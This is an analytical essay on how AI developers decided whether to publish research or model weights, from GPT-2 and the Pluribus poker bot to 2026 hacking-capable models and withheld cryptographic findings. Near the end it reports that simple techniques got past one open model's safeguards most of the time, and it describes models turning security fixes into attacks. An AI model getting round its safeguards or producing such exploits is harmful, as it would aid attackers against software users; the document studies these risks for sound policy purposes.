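The value of *D* depends on whether defenders have something useful to build. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which normally means telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied, as security researchers often do, that secrecy offers little protection and that defenders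 need to study the attack.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the software's maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time.

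They expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software, because a program that imitates people exploits useful habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse will often help attackers more than defenders. Their analysis does not consider the other benefits of publishing.

People gain most from a publication when they can use it but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Code helps people with modest skills most, since experts can rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model. Pluribus's code would have been useful to an amateur programmer, and AlphaStar's weights to almost anyone with a gaming computer.

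A poker site can close a bot's account, but recognizing the bot is harder. With a copy of Pluribus, a site could have checked whether a suspicious account bluffed and folded about as often as the program would. But honest professionals who study with solvers aim for similar frequencies, and a cheat could alter the program slightly. Publication would have helped amateur cheats more than it helped the sites. A developer could also give the program only to the sites, which would provide most of the defensive benefit without helping amateur cheats.

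Chess sites and the people who cheat on them already have the strongest engines. AlphaZero's weights would have added almost nothing for either group, so *h* and *D* are both close to zero and *V* is about −*d* × *b*. By this measure, withholding the weights deprived the public of some benefit without protecting anyone.

Readers of generated text often never learn that a machine may have written it. Training and tools help a little. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which software that highlights improbable words raised people's accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. OpenAI's detector exceeded 90% accuracy only on passages of about 70 words or more, which is longer than many social media posts.

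Attackers can also adapt. Grover's developers found that if they screened its articles with a detector before publishing them, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector also trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to give detectors to everyone. Adaptation also limits what OpenAI could achieve in its nine months, because a detector finished in November could soon be out of date.

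### Short delays and hidden weaknesses

The formula treats every month as equally harmful, but a few months can matter a great deal if the danger is tied to a particular date. A text generator that appears a month after an election can do less damage than one that appears a month before. In 2018, some of OpenAI's staff argued against a release before that November's American midterm elections, though the company did not announce GPT-2 and begin its staged release until three months after the vote.

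A short delay is also useful if defenders have a specific task to finish. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. His comparison is a fair criticism of a delay in which nobody builds anything, but OpenAI's partners and engineers used the time, and its detector improved considerably between May and November. Poker sites publish too little about their methods to show whether they used the years after Pluribus in the same way.

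Secrecy can also keep defenders from finding a weakness, which would make *D* negative. Outsiders found KataGo's blind spot because they could play against it freely. A similar flaw in a retired program like AlphaGo would endanger nobody. The objection is stronger if other people are building systems by the same method, or if defenders must prepare for a model they can't examine, a complaint Zellers's group made about GPT-2.

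Sharing a system privately with researchers answers part of this objection but raises the risk of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. Anyone with a copy can end the delay, so each recipient counts as another developer in the earlier calculation. If 20 research groups have the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

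## How release practice changed between 2019 and 2026

By 2026 the leading American AI companies normally sold access to their strongest models and kept the weights private. OpenAI had hoped for something like this when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but that decision may not have caused the change, because a company that sells access also has a commercial reason to keep the weights. The best evidence that one decision influenced another is a document in which the later developer cites the earlier case. Few such documents exist, and most of them concern GPT-2. No developer of a large language model seems to have cited Pluribus as a precedent.

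### Proposals for shared rules

GPT-2's staged release influenced the first attempts to write shared rules for publishing AI research. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and advocacy groups, spent two years consulting researchers about how to publish work that people could misuse. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (Partnership on AI, 2021) cited the staged release as a pilot for responsible publication. It also cited a 2020 rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work.

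Without the NeurIPS rule, outsiders might never have learned why ReBeL's developers withheld its poker code. The developers gave their reason in the impact statement of their paper, which appeared at the 2020 conference, and not in the announcement.

Partnership on AI made six recommendations. It asked researchers to report more about their work (its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing it used) and to discuss possible harms routinely. It asked research managers to look for harms early in a project and to praise staff who find them. It asked conferences and journals to have reviewers consider a paper's consequences and to set up a separate review for risky papers. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus paper would have done well on reporting its computing but badly on reporting its consequences.

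These recommendations were voluntary and dealt mainly with research papers. Partnership on AI left rules for product releases to later work, although OpenAI had by then been selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, for almost a year. Partnership on AI also found that researchers disagreed about whether they were responsible at all for the consequences of their work.

Toby Shevlane had interviewed OpenAI's staff about the GPT-2 episode for a thesis. His *Structured Access* (2022) argued that developers should treat AI software as a tool that people can use at arm's length, as well as information that they can share. The developer has to limit what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs on the developer's own computers. Putting a program online is not enough to meet this standard,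 since cheats could consult Cepheus's public website during a real game.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's main report on GPT-2, had moved to the AI company Hugging Face by 2023. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman set out six levels of access. Well-known systems fit these levels roughly as follows.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read about the system | AlphaZero |
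| Gradual or staged | Get stronger versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the system on the developer's site | OpenAI Five, for four days |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the system | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights | Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta |
| Fully open | Also study and repeat the training | OpenGPT-2 |

Each step down the table gives outsiders more access and the developer less control. Staged release is an exception because it describes a change over time and can end at any level. Solaiman observed that large companies kept their powerful systems closed, while groups founded on openness released theirs. Keeping a system closed limits misuse, but it also concentrates power in the company that owns it.

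### Selling access and giving away weights

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It explained in its announcement that the income would pay for research, that few small organizations could run so large a model themselves, and that a service would let it respond to misuse. Referring to GPT-2, it argued that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is public, whereas a company selling access can approve customers and cut them off. The announcement documents a link between the GPT-2 case and a later decision, though within one company. It doesn't show which reason mattered most, because OpenAI would have had a good commercial reason to keep GPT-3's weights even if nobody had worried about GPT-2.

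Google was more cautious at first. When it announced its image generator Imagen in May 2022, it withheld the code and a public demonstration because of possible misuse and biases in the web images used for training. It also kept its conversational model LaMDA mostly in-house. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four months Google had opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to the public. The timing suggests that a competitor's success changed Google's practice more than any argument about norms had. Even so, Google offered only hosted access to Bard and did not release the weights of the model behind it.

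Meta was more open with Cicero, a program for Diplomacy that it introduced in November 2022. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero used a language model to negotiate and a planning program to choose its moves, and in 40 online games it scored more than twice the average of the human players. Meta published the code and invited researchers to apply for access to the recorded human games. The developers included Noam Brown and Anton Bakhtin, who had withheld ReBeL's poker code two years earlier. Diplomacy players rarely compete for money, so a cheat would gain little from the code. The two decisions suggest that the group judged each game by what a cheat could earn from it. However, Cicero's skill at persuading people could be misused outside the game, a risk that poker code hardly has.

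In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. That July, Meta let anyone who accepted its license download the next version, Llama 2, and use it for most commercial purposes. Other companies followed, including several in China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

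OpenAI released gpt-oss that August and described it as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI had no such test for GPT-2 in February 2019. Altman's remark suggests that competition helped prompt the release, while the GPT-2 experience may have influenced how carefully OpenAI handled it.

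### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at hacking and that the company did not plan to offer to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

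Anthropic feared that other models would soon have the same abilities as Mythos Preview and that attackers would get hold of them. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners had studied a possible harm, but Anthropic's partners could prevent some harm by fixing flaws before attackers used them.

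Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April. Unlike OpenAI's first warning about GPT-2, a hash gives skeptics something to check later, although it does not show how dangerous a flaw is.

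Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a departure from how companies had released their best proprietary models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, called it a "differential access program". Anthropic's announcement does not mention Pluribus or GPT-2, but two of the company's founders had been involved with GPT-2. Jack Clark had tried to talk Connor Leahy out of publishing his copy of the model, and Dario Amodei was one of its developers.

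### Whether the danger justified the restriction

Skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, much as researchers had accused OpenAI in 2019, but this time outsiders had much better evidence. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in.

Mythos Preview was a clear advance at writing exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure that skill, and put the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons found the two models equally good, but they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. *Our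 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But the organizations also had a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

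The added risk of releasing Mythos Preview came mostly from its skill at writing exploits. Its partners' gains came partly from Anthropic's funding, which could instead have paid for more use of an older model. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was real, because wide access would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster to prevent a rise in successful attacks.

### From fifty organizations to the public

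By June 2, the first 50 or so partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position less than three months earlier, when the company considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

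Fable 5's safeguards passed questions on topics that Anthropic considered risky to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. A small group of security teams received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. OpenAI had no way to separate useful from harmful uses of GPT-2, but a company that hosts its model can try to do so for each request.

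Anthropic had described this plan in April. It wanted to offer models like Mythos Preview widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. But Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it had a commercial reason to decide quickly. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) describes heated competition with OpenAI for business customers. Fable 5 was also priced 60% below Mythos Preview. The release is consistent with both an honest plan and commercial pressure, and its speed alone doesn't show which mattered more.

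Restricted access then became a regular part of Anthropic's business. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use models that block fewer of their requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it also limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, following its own safety policy or thinking of the stock market, since both companies were preparing to go public.

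### How long a private model stays ahead

Because anyone can download an open-weight model, the gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how much time a company gains by restricting its own model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two leading Chinese models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, uses Epoch AI's tests and puts the gap at six to seven months. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

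The gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends on the ability measured, so a company that wants to know how long it can hold back one dangerous skill needs an estimate for that skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability on December 3 and found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

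Models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's took about five months to appear. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which can also build complete exploits on its own. In their tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so they had an interest in this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky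 biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

Anthropic's partners used those five months better than anyone seems to have used the years after Pluribus. They had a specific job and the tool to do it. However, Anthropic's figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws the partners found, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed.

Security fixes have also become riskier to publish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders is weaker if a cheap public model can turn a fix into an attack before users get the update.

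### The withheld attacks on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised stronger safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

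Anthropic's conduct in similar cases suggests that it withheld the work because of the harm it could do. In July, it published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES (Anthropic, 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*). Neither affected any system in use. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), five days before the joint statement Anthropic also announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Anthropic published attacks that threatened nobody but withheld those on cryptography that people rely on, much as Brown and colleagues had released ReBeL's code for a dice game but not for poker.

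These weaknesses are harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw because they lie in the mathematics. The remedy is to replace the cryptography with *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. Every organization has to change its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish in several years' time but now aim for the first half of 2027. Many organizations with fewer engineers will presumably take longer.

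Withholding the methods may not give all owners of vulnerable systems enough time to fix them. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, and the companies themselves pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Attackers can also learn from the announcement that a search is worth the effort. But without the announcement, owners would have had less reason to hurry, and with open-weight models only six or seven months behind in hacking, they would have had little time to lose.

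A partial warning also causes problems. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of seemingly mixed messages, in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat and the price of Bitcoin plunged. On December 2 the National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up in the move to the new standards, while another government statement that day denied any immediate and widespread threat. Naming the algorithms would have reassured the owners of unaffected systems, but also shown attackers where to look.

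### Comparison with the poker decisions

| | Pluribus and ReBeL | Claude Mythos Preview | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Cheating at online poker, though not in the Pluribus paper | Attackers finding and exploiting software flaws | Weak cryptography on the internet, with no algorithms named |
| Who received a warning first | No known private warning | Makers of the affected software, partner organizations and US officials | US government |
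| What the developers shared instead | Papers, pseudocode, Pluribus's 10,000 hands, ReBeL's code for Liar's Dice | Hosted access for partners, details of fixed flaws, hashes of others | The existence of the weaknesses and advice to change standards |
| Date or condition for release | None | Better safeguards, for later models of the same class | None |

Anthropic gave the most concrete description of the potential harm because it could point to flaws in particular programs. Brown's warnings about Pluribus were more general. In the cryptography case, outsiders know what kind of harm to expect but can't judge its size, so they have to trust the two companies and the governments those companies have briefed.

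Poker sites were best placed to limit the damage from Pluribus, roughly as software makers were with Mythos Preview. Brown and Sandholm seem never to have offered the sites the program privately, though it would have been only a modest help in spotting bots. A warning is much more useful to a software maker, which can end the problem by fixing the flaw.

Brown and Sandholm published how Pluribus worked but let nobody outside the team use it, whereas Anthropic let about 50 organizations use Mythos Preview but did not publish how to build it. Other researchers learned more from the Pluribus team, while the people at risk got more practical help from Anthropic. Cost explains part of the difference. Pluribus was so cheap to train that the code was the part worth withholding. A language model of Mythos Preview's size is expensive to train, and hosting it lets the owner charge for access as well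 as control it.

OpenAI's promise to discuss GPT-2 again after six months was more specific about timing than any of the decisions in the table. Anthropic set a condition instead of a date, which makes sense if nobody knows how long good safeguards will take, but it also left Anthropic to judge its own progress. It did promise to report publicly within 90 days on what Project Glasswing had found. The cryptography statement contains no date or condition, although an obvious condition would be to publish the methods once most important systems have changed to the new standards.

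Brown and Sandholm set no date or condition for reviewing their decision either, so nothing prompted them to revisit it, even as poker bots spread. The team does not seem to have said publicly whether it still considers the code too risky to release.
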